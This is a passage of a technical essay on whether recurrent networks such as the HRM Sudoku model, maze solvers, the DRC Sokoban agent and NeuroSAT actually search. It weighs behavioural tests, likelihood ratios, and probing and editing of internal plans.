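If each attempt independently has a 0.1 chance of solving a puzzle, ten attempts solve 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of puzzles on average, and 20 solve 88%. The curve rises fastest at the start because each attempt solves about a tenth of the puzzles that remain.

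Real test sets mix easy and hard puzzles, which flattens the curve. If p is 0.2 for half the puzzles and zero for the rest, one attempt still solves 10% on average. But ten attempts solve only 45%, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. A plateau therefore doesn't rule out repeated attempts.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that the HRM solves hard Sudokus in roughly this way. Its average error over the test set fell smoothly from step to step, but on individual puzzles the error dropped quickly to a fairly low level, stayed there for many steps, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it. If different puzzles reach zero at different steps, the average can fall smoothly even though hardly any puzzle improves gradually.

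This complicates Rodrigues and Kang's description of the same model as one that refines its solution iteratively. They compared it with two other recurrent transformers and with baselines that did not repeatedly update an answer. The average number of wrong cells fell steadily over 16 steps in all three recurrent models but stayed above 30 in the baselines. These averages fit gradual refinement and sudden jumps equally well. Plots of single puzzles are much better evidence for distinguishing the two.

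Ren and Liu found that the plateaus often occurred near stable states that gave wrong answers. When they started the model close to the correct stable state, it solved the puzzle in one or two steps, but when they started it near the wrong one, it could stay there indefinitely. They also counted conflicts, one for each extra copy of a digit in a row, column or box. In one puzzle, the wrong stable state appeared to be a shallow minimum of this count, so moving from there to the correct answer would add conflicts before removing them all. Ren and Liu warn that it is premature to conclude that the model minimizes conflicts. If it did, it would have something like an evaluation criterion, one of the requirements for search.

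The researchers then gave the model more attempts by changing which digit stood for which, such as by swapping all the threes and sevens. This gives the model a new input without changing the puzzle's logic. They took a majority vote among the passes that the model's learned stopping rule had ended, and counted the other passes as failures. Using nine relabeled versions of each puzzle raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Using ten versions of the model saved at different points in training instead raised it to 64.2%, and combining both methods raised it to 85.4%. When they also added easier puzzles to the training data, accuracy reached 96.9%.

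If the nine attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability 0.55, at least one would succeed on more than 99.9% of puzzles. The actual figure of 73.2% is lower partly because the right answer also had to win the vote. The model also probably failed repeatedly on the same puzzles, which would make its attempts far from independent.

Ren and Liu take the improvement as further evidence of guessing, since the number of attempts usually matters less in deliberate reasoning. This argument is weaker than their plots of single puzzles, because a tree search with a time limit can also do better if it restarts and considers moves in a different order. They also created these attempts by rerunning the whole model, which doesn't show that the steps within one run are separate attempts.

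A more direct test would compare 30 uninterrupted steps with three runs of ten steps from different random starts, counting a puzzle as solved if any step gives the right answer. If each step is an independent attempt, both should solve about the same number of puzzles. By contrast, a prefix sum that takes 25 consecutive steps would fail in all three short runs.

Of the alternatives discussed so far, repeated attempts come closest to search. A network that generates complete answers, checks each for conflicts and keeps one that has none is doing a crude search. A network that moves between states until it reaches a stable one has no separate step for evaluating candidates, and some of its stable states are wrong. We can't tell from the jumps in the HRM's error which description is right.

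### Picking the best answer afterward

A recurrent network gives an answer at every iteration, so the experimenter has to choose which one to score. Suppose a network has a 30% chance of being right at each of five iterations, with independent errors. It scores 30% at any fixed iteration, but counting a puzzle as solved if any of the five answers is right raises the score to 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. This figure rises with more iterations, even though the later answers are no better than the earlier ones.

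Choosing the network's most confident answer is more reasonable because it doesn't require knowing the solution. In this example, the score could still be anywhere from 30% to 83%, depending on how well confidence predicts correctness. The complete procedure generates candidates, evaluates them and selects one, but the selection happens in the experimenter's scoring rule.

Schwarzschild and colleagues used this rule in 2021, after finding that confidence was a good guide to correctness. The rule could help only the recurrent networks in their comparison, because a feed-forward network gives only one answer. Bansal and colleagues kept it for the older design, where they say it slightly reduces overthinking. For networks with recall or progressive loss, they scored the ordinary output, so their results on very large mazes don't depend on choosing an iteration for each maze.

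The control is to score every instance after the same number of iterations and plot the results separately for each number. Popescu and colleagues call this a forced exit. They also tested rules for stopping early, setting the thresholds on 50,000 validation examples and measuring accuracy on another 50,000. In several settings, simple rules based on confidence matched or outperformed stopping components that were trained with the network. So a network's confidence can carry information about whether it has finished its calculation. But a curve based on the most confident answer still depends on both how good the answers are and how well confidence selects among them.

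Forced exits don't completely remove the influence of a learned stopping component. During training, this component also determines how much the error at each loop counts, so it shapes the answers it later chooses among. Popescu and colleagues therefore trained comparison networks using a loss that gave the error at each loop a fixed weight. For these networks, neither the training objective nor the score depends on a learned decision about when to stop.

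### What tree search would predict

An exhaustive tree search should benefit much more slowly from extra computation. If every position allows b moves, there are bᵈ sequences of d moves, so looking one move farther ahead multiplies the work by b. Sokoban has four moves, so there are about one million sequences of 10 moves and over four million of 11. Doubling the computation of a program that examines them one at a time extends its look-ahead by only half a move. The few extra ticks that the DRC(3,3) gets from six thinking steps would barely help such a program on a level that takes 30 moves.

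A network that gains steadily from a few extra steps may still be searching, because it may examine more than one sequence at a time. A convolutional network updates every position on the grid at once, so it could explore a maze by sending out a wave from the start that enters all the corridors at a junction in the same iteration. The number of iterations would then grow with the distance to the goal, regardless of the number of branches along the way.

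Such a wave can also compare routes. Each cell can record which neighbor the wave first came from and ignore later arrivals from other routes. When the wave reaches the goal, the network can trace these records back to the start to find the shortest path. This is breadth-first search, and its forward wave takes no more iterations than sending a signal along a single corridor of the same length.

The table compares these possibilities using invented numbers. For serial calculation and both kinds of search, the problems are divided equally among solution lengths of one to 20 steps. The settling memory starts at 50% and halves the gap to its 80% ceiling at each step. Averaging and repeated attempts use the figures given earlier. The exhaustive search has three possible moves at each position, and a problem counts as solved once the search has examined every sequence up to the required length.

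| Share solved after | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal travel or serial calculation | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Settling memory | 65% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Averaging | 69% | 87% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Repeated attempts, or picking the best answer | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| Exhaustive search, one sequence at a time | 0% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
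| Exhaustive search, all branches in parallel | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Parallel search and serial calculation give exactly the same curve, so even a perfect measurement of performance against computation could not distinguish them. The other curves would be harder to recognize in an experiment, where several mechanisms may operate together and the distribution of difficulty is unknown.

Parallel search needs somewhere to store its branches. In a maze, different branches can be stored in the different cells they occupy, and routes that meet can merge. In Sokoban, a branch is an arrangement of boxes, and many arrangements use the same squares. The DRC(3,3) stores 192 numbers for each of 100 squares, and these 19,200 numbers are far too few to record a million move sequences separately. If it searches in parallel, it must discard most branches, merge many of them or plan for parts of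 the board separately.

Varying a network's width, the number of features it stores at each position, could help test for parallel search. A parallel search should stop improving when it has more branches than it can store, and a wider network should reach this limit later. But width can help for other reasons. Bansal and colleagues found that their prefix-sum networks kept improving with width up to about 400 features per position, although prefix sums have no branches to store. A useful test would therefore compare problems with many branches to problems with few, keeping solution length equal, to see whether extra width helps more when there are many branches.

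### Thinking steps and the nodes expanded by A*

Taufeeque and colleagues found little or no correlation between the number of thinking steps the DRC needed for a level and the number of nodes (positions) A* expanded to solve it. Their main text reports no correlation, but a caption mentions a weak one toward the end of the range.

A* ranks each partial solution by the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves still to come. The estimate in this experiment ignored walls and allowed several boxes to use the same target. On some levels this made it much too low, so A* explored many positions that looked promising but did not lead to a solution. Two levels with equally long solutions can therefore differ greatly in the number of nodes A* expands. Solving a level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on one processor.

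The comparison makes it unlikely that the DRC expands positions one by one in the same order as A*, because levels on which A* expands more nodes should then need clearly more thinking steps. The DRC's limited computation also makes this unlikely. Even 16 thinking steps provide only 48 ticks, while a program that runs for minutes examines far more than 48 positions.

But the result is only weak evidence against a search that expands many branches at once, because its running time would depend on the depth of the solution, not the number of nodes. Thinking steps did increase with solution length, as expected from parallel search, but also from any procedure that builds a single plan from one end to the other. The missing correlation therefore can't distinguish between the two main remaining explanations.

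The number of thinking steps is also a rough measure of how much computation a level requires. It leaves out computation done during ordinary moves and pacing, so a level that the agent solves with no thinking steps counts as zero, whether its plan was ready at once or took ten moves to finish. Some levels may need thinking steps only because an early push would ruin them. The researchers recorded the smallest number of steps that worked, so a level solved by luck with two steps counts as two even if the agent fails with four. Such noise weakens a correlation even when there is a real relationship.

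Counting ticks until the plan inside the network stops changing would give a better measure of thinking time. An experimenter could then group levels by solution length and check whether A*'s node count still predicts thinking time within each group. Comparing several algorithms, including one that only extends and repairs a single plan, would also help. If the node count of some search algorithm predicted thinking time better than solution length did, that would be good evidence for search.

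Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the DRC(3,3) does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. Their two main reasons were the A* comparison and their failure to find separate values for competing plans inside the network. They add that the agent might search with a different heuristic, and that their remaining evidence fits both search and the gradual refinement of a plan. The A* result alone should only slightly change our estimate of whether the network searches.

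### Illustration: likelihood ratios

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network passes a behavioral test with probability 0.8 if it searches, 0.8 if it iterates without searching, and 0.05 if it uses lookup. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For a pass, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 for search against lookup and 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 for search against iteration without search.

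Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the test. Suppose we start with a probability of 10% for search, 60% for other iteration and 30% for lookup. If the network passes, these become about 14%, 83% and 3%. Search is now slightly more probable, but only because lookup is much less probable. Other iteration is still six times as probable as search.

A pass on both tests counts as 16 × 16 = 256 to 1 against lookup only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the other. The results aren't independent for deep thinking networks, because larger problems usually need more iterations. When a network solves a large maze only after extra iterations, that one result counts as a pass on both tests.

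The two results can also share a cause. Anil and colleagues found that networks did better on harder problems when their long-run behavior depended less on where they started. Changes to training that encouraged this property improved performance on harder problems, and changes that discouraged it made performance worse. A stable repeated step lets a network run longer without losing its answer and handle problems that need more steps. A network may therefore pass both tests because of one property, which it can have whether or not it searches.

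A network that relies mainly on lookup might have a few general features that help it on both tests. Suppose that such a network has a 40% chance of passing the extrapolation test after passing the extra-computation test, while a network that searches or iterates has a 95% chance. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.4 ≈ 2.4 against lookup. Together, the two passes give a ratio of about 38 to 1, much less than the 256 to 1 they would give if the tests were independent. The tests are more nearly independent when harder instances need no extra steps, as when Guez and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban levels without adding thinking steps.

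Repeating the tests doesn't help distinguish search from other iteration, because each result multiplies the odds by 1. The experimenter needs a test that the two kinds of network would pass at different rates, such as solving mazes with loops. If a network that searches solves them with probability 0.8 and one that fills dead ends solves them with probability 0.05, a pass favors search by 16 to 1. A failure, like the one Knutson and colleagues observed, favors dead-end filling by 0.95 / 0.2, or almost 5 to 1.

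## What was found inside networks that pass the tests

Search and other kinds of iteration get the same results on the two behavioral tests, so distinguishing them requires evidence from inside the networks. Researchers can compare a network's answers, including its mistakes, with those of a known algorithm, or they can read its activations and edit them to see what changes. They have done this for several networks that do better with more steps, and the findings differ considerably between networks.

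### Dead-end filling in the maze network

The maze network that Bansal and colleagues trained on 9×9 mazes passes both tests easily. Its answers closely match those of dead-end filling, so it seems to pass without searching.

For example, the correct path through a maze might run from the start S through cells a, b and c to the goal G. A side passage from a starts at cell d, then forks into two branches, one with only the cell e and the other with f followed by g. Another side passage, from c, has only the cell h. In each round, the rule blocks every cell with only one open neighbor, except S and G.

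| Round | Cells blocked | Cells still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e, g, h | S, a, b, c, G, d, f |
| 2 | f | S, a, b, c, G, d |
| 3 | d | S, a, b, c, G |
| 4 | none | S, a, b, c, G |

The fork at d stays open until both of its branches have gone, so the longer branch sets the number of rounds.

Now suppose one more cell, i, joins d to h, creating a loop. The rule blocks e and g, then f, then stops with the whole loop still open. Its answer has eight cells, but the shortest path has five.

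Wrong answers like this one make the rule recognizable. A maze without loops has only one correct path, so any network that solves it agrees with dead-end filling, whatever its method. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. Its answers were identical to the network's on 98.8% of the mazes, including many where both were wrong. Dead-end filling can't compare routes, and a network that could compare them would be very unlikely to leave the same loops in its answers.

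The fixed-point network from Anil's group also solves mazes larger than those in its training data, but its answers often differ from those of dead-end filling. On large mazes and mazes with many loops, it usually gives the dead-end-filling answer with some segments missing. The comparison counts a single differing pixel as a disagreement, so the low agreement score probably makes the two networks look more different than they are.

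Agreement on final answers is weaker evidence than agreement at every step. Knutson and colleagues say that a network "emulates" an algorithm when the two give the same outputs, and they cite a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and colleagues for some evidence that this network also matches dead-end filling step by step. The match isn't exact. The network makes mistakes when the start has several open neighbors, where dead-end filling would succeed, and it recovers when an experimenter swaps in a new maze halfway through, which the plain rule could not do.

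A slightly different rule would explain the recovery. At every iteration, a cell could send a signal to a neighbor if the cell is the start or the goal, or if it receives a signal from any of its other neighbors. The answer would be the start, the goal and every cell that receives signals from two sides. In a maze without loops, nothing sends a signal out of a dead end, so signals left over from an earlier maze soon disappear. In a maze with a loop, signals pass along both sides of the loop, so both sides stay in the answer. This rule would make the same mistakes as dead-end filling on loops, but it could reopen a blocked cell. The rule is only a possibility, but it shows how a network could give an algorithm's answers without following its steps.

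This network is technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points in a maze that has no loops, and it produces a new route if the goal moves. But it can pursue only a very narrow range of goals, and it does not search under the definition that requires generating and evaluating candidates, since neither version of the rule compares routes. Saying that the network doesn't search seems more informative than calling it an optimizer for connecting points, because only the first description predicts its failures on loops.

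### Reading and editing the Sokoban agent's plan

Many different algorithms could produce the same moves in Sokoban, so comparing outputs would show little about which one a network uses. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for plans inside the DRC. They labeled each square by the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. They used similar labels for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square.

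The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers recorded complete attempts before assigning them. They then trained a probe to predict each square's label from the 32 numbers that one of the agent's layers stores there. If g stands for these numbers and wₖ for the probe's weights for label k, then

score for label k = wₖ · g,

and the probe picks the label with the highest score. With five labels it has only 160 weights, probably too few to work out a plan from the board by itself. As a check, the researchers trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse. Letting a probe see a 3×3 patch of activations instead of a single square barely helped, so the agent seems to store the plan for each square at that square.

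When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the agent first planned an obvious but infeasible route, then replaced it with a longer one. The agent also formed plans in levels with extra boxes and adapted them when walls appeared or disappeared. The researchers conclude that the agent's method strongly resembles a parallel bidirectional search. They reached this conclusion by inspecting examples, and a procedure that repairs a single plan could also produce a plan that grows and then changes.

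A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the agent uses its plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They edited the stored numbers by adding a probe's weights to them:

g′ = g + wₖ.

On the short route, they added the weights for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. In 200 levels where a box had two possible routes, editing the third layer made the agent choose the long one 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. In another 200 levels, where the agent had two possible walking routes, the figures were 98.8% and 27.8%. The result for boxes is more convincing despite the lower success rate, because random edits rarely had the same effect.

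Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on standard difficult levels. They made the smallest change that would raise a probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p),

where h is the list of stored numbers and p is the probe's weights for that direction. If the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit adds exactly 18 to the score. If the score is already above 30, the edit changes nothing. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

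Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's behavior as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. They consider this measure fairer because the agent tends not to make pushes that would obviously ruin the level. But if three independent attempts each had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one would work in 87% of cases, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a stronger effect. The 49.3% rate is good evidence that the plan guides the agent, since each edit changed only one square and left the rest of the old plan in place.

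Edits to the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for Bush and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the levels. While the agent is pushing a box, the plan for the box determines where the agent goes, so its own planned path matters mainly when it is walking freely. In the levels Bush and colleagues built for this test, the agent had to walk to a distant part of the board before it could push anything.

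Both groups found that the plan improves with computation. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in 1,000 attempts, and the probes' scores rose over those ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw the planned routes get longer. But the scores measure how well the plan predicts the agent's later moves, so an agent that faithfully carried out a bad plan would score perfectly. Rising scores show that the agent settles on a plan, and the evidence that the plan gets better is that the agent also solves more levels.

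### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives a more detailed account of the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for each square. In 30 of the 96 channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in one direction. High numbers at three consecutive squares in a "box right" channel, for example, mean three pushes to the right. Another 29 channels combine several directions. The paper calls all 59 of them path channels.

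Some of these channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The agent can therefore plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done.

To test whether these channels carry the plan, the researchers erased what the channels had kept from the previous time step. This reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. The researchers also tried to change the agent's next action by editing the box channels directly, and succeeded in 86.3% of cases.

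The network extends the plan using kernels, small grids of weights that determine how the new value at a square depends on the old values around it. Suppose a box is at the left end of a corridor, on square 1, and its target is on square 8. The initial layers mark a push to the right at square 1. A forward kernel copies this mark to square 2, since that's where the push would leave the box, then to square 3, and so on. Meanwhile, a backward kernel works back from the target, marking square 7, where the last push must begin, then square 6, and so on, until the two chains of marks meet in the middle.

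Other kernels let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. Walls and other obstacles add negative values to the path channels, and the same kernels spread these values back along the route. If a route leads into a wall, its activation therefore weakens from the wall backward, and another route can replace it.

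In one 20×20 level, for example, a chain growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it could continue up or turn left. It goes up, turns right and runs into a wall. Negative activation then spreads back to the junction, and the chain grows to the left instead until it meets the chain coming from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network kept the first route and planned to push the box through the wall.

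The researchers repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to lose more than half its strength next to a square with a negative value. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. Negative values in short-term channels have other uses, which may explain the lower figure.

When a box can leave a square in two directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other, and only the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

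This account also explains why the agent fails zig-zag levels of 16×16 and larger. The activation fades as a route gets longer, and in a 40×40 level it could not carry the plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zags up to 25×25. As a simplified illustration, if each square passed on 85% of the activation, only 9% would remain after 15 squares. With weights 1.2 times as large, each square would pass on 102%, and the activation would no longer fade.

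In this case, the agent's failure on the extrapolation test was misleading. The agent already had a method that worked on the larger zig-zags, but its signal was too weak to cover the distance. Extra thinking steps could not help because they applied the same weak kernels more times. Even with stronger weights, the activation fades again on much larger levels, and increasing the weights further can leave the plan stuck in a loop.

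### When the plan appears in training

If the agent benefits from thinking steps because it uses them to improve its plan, that benefit should appear at about the same time as its ability to plan. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read its plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than with none. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent began to benefit reliably only after it represented its plan fairly well.

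The correlation alone is weak evidence, because most abilities improve early in training, so almost any two would rise together. The order matters more, because if the agent had benefited from thinking steps well before probes could detect a plan, the plan could not have explained the benefit.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* tracked the connections that make competing directions suppress each other in its own agent. For each saved version of the network, the researchers calculated

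(s − c) / (|s| + |c|),

where s is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and c is the average weight to channels for other directions. The result is +1 when each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. It rose from about −1 early in training to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total.

However, the measure is +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, whether the weights are 0.5 and −0.2 or 0.005 and −0.002. The competition between directions therefore had the right form by 19 million steps, but it may still have been weak, and the weights kept growing afterward. This fits the timing of the benefit from thinking steps, since the same agent had gained most of that benefit by 70 million steps.

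### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the DRC does not search. They had seen it revise its plans but had not found two plans present at the same time or any mechanism for choosing between them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper by four of the same researchers, reports both. It argues that the agent has, at least in part, the four components of a search algorithm. The table shows one way to match these components to the network.

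| Component of search | Closest match in the DRC | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Box positions implied by the path channels | No complete picture of a future board |
| Model of what each move does | Extension kernels, with negative values at obstacles | Covers only nearby squares |
| Rule for what to explore next | Stronger weights for going straight than for turning | Extends many routes at once |
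| Value for choosing a plan | Strength of activation along a route | Doesn't measure length or reward |

The main dispute is about the value function. Activation along a route behaves somewhat like a value, since targets strengthen it, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the route with the strongest activation. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the path channels contain no such penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first and then suppresses the others.

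The total length of a route made no difference to whether the agent chose it. The researchers tested this with a box that could reach its target by a route of seven squares or one of 13. They edited the agent's memory so that each route was missing only two squares. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation, and the agent chose it. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter one.

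The result shows that the agent's criterion for choosing routes differs from the reward it received in training. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and describes this difference as benign. The result doesn't settle whether the agent searches, because breadth-first search also accepts the first route to arrive.

The agent now seems to meet two of the three conditions in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search. It generates several partial plans and selects among them. Whether it also evaluates their predicted outcomes depends on what counts as an outcome. It detects when a route runs into a wall, which is one consequence of the route, but the important consequences in Sokoban often involve other boxes. It also chooses directions square by square and may never assign a value to a whole plan.

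A good test would use two routes of equal length, one of which permanently blocks another box. An experimenter could watch the activation before any push. If the harmful route's activation weakened because of the route's effect on the other box, the agent would be evaluating an outcome, which almost anyone would accept as search. If the agent chose only by built-in directional preferences, it would pick the harmful route about half the time across the level and its mirror image. The connections between channels do contain such a preference, favoring down over right when two routes are otherwise equal.

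The current evidence makes search more likely than the 2024 study suggested, though perhaps only in a limited, local form. Four more DRCs trained from different random starts also developed path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions, so the mechanism isn't unique to one network. It is still unclear why the agent sometimes switches between boxes to save distance, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change its plan. If the agent does compare whole plans, the mechanism that compares them might produce this unexplained behavior.

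### NeuroSAT

An earlier network, NeuroSAT, passes both tests on satisfiability (SAT) problems, which conventional programs solve by search. A SAT problem is a list of conditions called clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. Each part of a clause, such as "x₂ is false", is called a literal.

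Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, built a network that stores 128 numbers for every literal and every clause. In each iteration, the network updates each clause's numbers using those of its literals, then updates each literal's numbers using those of its clauses and its negation. At the end, it computes a vote from each literal's numbers, and the average vote gives the answer, satisfiable or not. The same update works for any number of variables and can run for any number of iterations.

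The training problems came in pairs. The researchers added random clauses until a problem became unsatisfiable, then made a satisfiable copy by reversing one literal in the last clause. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the network could not use rough statistics such as the number of clauses to tell them apart. The network trained on problems with 10 to 40 variables for 26 iterations, and the only training label for each problem was whether a solution existed.

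On new problems with 40 variables, the network was right 85% of the time. It recognized 73% of the satisfiable problems and rarely called an unsatisfiable one satisfiable. It solved much larger problems when run for more iterations, sometimes hundreds or thousands. It also worked on SAT versions of other problems, such as coloring a small graph so that no two linked points share a color.

For the first several iterations, nearly every literal votes for "unsatisfiable" with low confidence. When the network succeeds, almost all of them then switch to "satisfiable" within a few iterations. At that point, the literals' stored numbers form two clusters, one for literals that are true in a solution and one for those that are false. The researchers didn't know which cluster meant "true", so they tried both, which gave a correct solution for 70% of the satisfiable problems. With 40 variables there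 are about a trillion possible assignments, so two guesses could hardly have succeeded unless the clusters already encoded a solution.

Selsam and colleagues describe the network as searching for a solution, which is fair in an everyday sense because it outputs "satisfiable" only after it has found one, even though nobody trained it to find solutions. But the evidence that it compares candidates is weak. Until the sudden change, plots of the network's state show the literals that will turn out true mixed together with those that will turn out false, and there is no clear sign that it tries and rejects complete assignments. It could be adjusting all the variables at once until they settle into a consistent pattern.

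NeuroSAT also never predicts with high confidence that a problem is unsatisfiable, however long it runs. A complete backtracking search would eventually run out of possibilities and could then report that the problem is unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT is therefore probably not doing a complete search, but it could be doing local search, which starts with an assignment and changes one or a few variables at a time to satisfy more clauses.

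*Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) provides some evidence on this possibility. It analyzed the numbers that NeuroSAT stores for each literal and found that the network, along with several modified versions, had learned the concept of support. In SAT, a variable's support is the number of clauses that only that variable satisfies. If five clauses depend entirely on x₁ being true, making it false would break all five. Local search programs use similar counts to decide which variable to change, so support could be part of an evaluation. A network could also use support to strengthen values that many clauses depend on, without comparing one assignment to another.

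*Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes QuerySAT, a network that makes several trial solutions while it runs, receives a score for each, and adjusts its strategy accordingly. It outperformed a message-passing network without this mechanism on every task the researchers tried. This may suggest that the message-passing network did not already compare candidates well internally. But outside scores could also help a network that does search, by making its own evaluations more accurate.

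Later designs keep the repeated update that makes the extra-computation test possible. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) describes the lack of a fixed limit on iterations as NeuroSAT's main advantage, and its own variants predict each variable's value directly after the last iteration. An experimenter could use the same kind of output to read an assignment at every iteration and count the unsatisfied clauses. If the network is doing a local search, most changes should reduce this count, and occasional increases should let it escape poor assignments. If the assignments were close to random at first and then suddenly became correct, that would be evidence against a search through complete candidate assignments.

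### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the recurrent transformer that does better on hard Sudokus when given extra steps. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes its two recurrent modules. The low-level module updates at every step, while the high-level module stays fixed during each cycle of several steps, then updates once. With three cycles of four steps, for example, the low-level module updates 12 times and the high-level module three times.

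This division suggests that one module plans and the other works out details, but it doesn't seem to explain the model's success. Ren and Liu cite two 2025 studies, by Ge and colleagues and by Jolicoeur-Martineau, which found that the two-module structure was not the main source of performance. Jolicoeur-Martineau's variant, the Tiny Recursive Model, gained little from extra depth when Tran and colleagues tested it on harder Sudokus.

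Ren and Liu therefore treat the whole model as one repeated block, called a segment:

zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, x),

where x is the encoded puzzle and zᵢ is the internal state after i segments. Training measures the error after every segment. To save computation, it adjusts the weights as if each segment's starting state were fixed, and so ignores how earlier segments produced that state.

Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut by assuming that the model stops changing once it has found the answer. The solution is then a fixed point, with z* = F(z*, x), and a small change in the weights θ moves it by

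dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

J measures how strongly a segment's output depends on its starting state. The shortcut leaves out the factor (I − J)⁻¹. If the state were a single number, this factor would be about 1.1 when J is 0.1, so leaving it out would do little harm, but it would be 10 when J is 0.9.

On puzzles as hard as those in training, the model kept its answer once it had found the solution. To test the assumption further, Ren and Liu gave it much easier puzzles, with only one row or even a single cell blank. It remained stable on these only about 75% of the time. In one example, its answer was correct for the first two segments and then became wrong. With a single blank cell, it sometimes never gave the right answer. The model produces a complete grid every time and can overwrite digits that the puzzle already contains.

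Tests of extrapolation normally use harder instances, so they would have missed this failure. The failure is also evidence that the network was not running a search with a reliable evaluation step. A puzzle with one blank cell has only nine candidate solutions, and checking each for repeated digits would identify the right one. A network that could make this check should not replace a correct grid with an incorrect one. However, the model had trained only on very hard puzzles, so a nearly complete grid may have been unfamiliar enough to disrupt a check that worked on other puzzles.

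On hard puzzles, the model can settle on a wrong answer. This is further evidence that it lacks such a check, since a search with one should reject a completed grid with two sevens in one row. In other failed runs, Ren and Liu saw the model's internal state wander without settling.

Ren and Liu then retrained the model with an easier copy of each puzzle, in which they filled in some of the blanks. The model stopped failing on simple puzzles and no longer drifted away from correct answers. But its accuracy on very hard Sudokus rose only from 55.0% to 59.9%. Drifting away from correct answers therefore can't have been its main difficulty on hard puzzles.

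## Applying the tests to language models

Most of the networks described so far solve one kind of puzzle and learned from examples that researchers generated. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and its training text may include the puzzle used to test it. Researchers can also give it more computation in several ways, which provide evidence about different things.

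### Loops, written reasoning and samples

A looped language model can run the same layers more times before producing each token. Most models can write out reasoning before answering, and any model can produce several answers for an outside program to choose from. A search could take place in a different part of the system in each case.

| Added computation | Where the candidates could be | What could choose among them |
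|---|---|---|
| More loops | Activations | The network, before it writes a token |
| More written reasoning | The text, and the activations behind it | The network, as it reads its own text |
| More sampled answers | Separate complete answers | An outside program, such as a vote or a checker |

Written reasoning adds serial computation because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. But only the chosen token returns to the first layer, and a token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits. A loop passes on the network's whole internal state, which may contain thousands of numbers per token. The two methods also differ in memory use, according to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), because written reasoning lengthens the text a model has to process and loops do not.

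Sampling is the least informative about the network, because the system as a whole may search even if the network retrieves every answer by lookup. The same is true of making repeated attempts and picking the best answer afterward.

### Huginn, a looped language model

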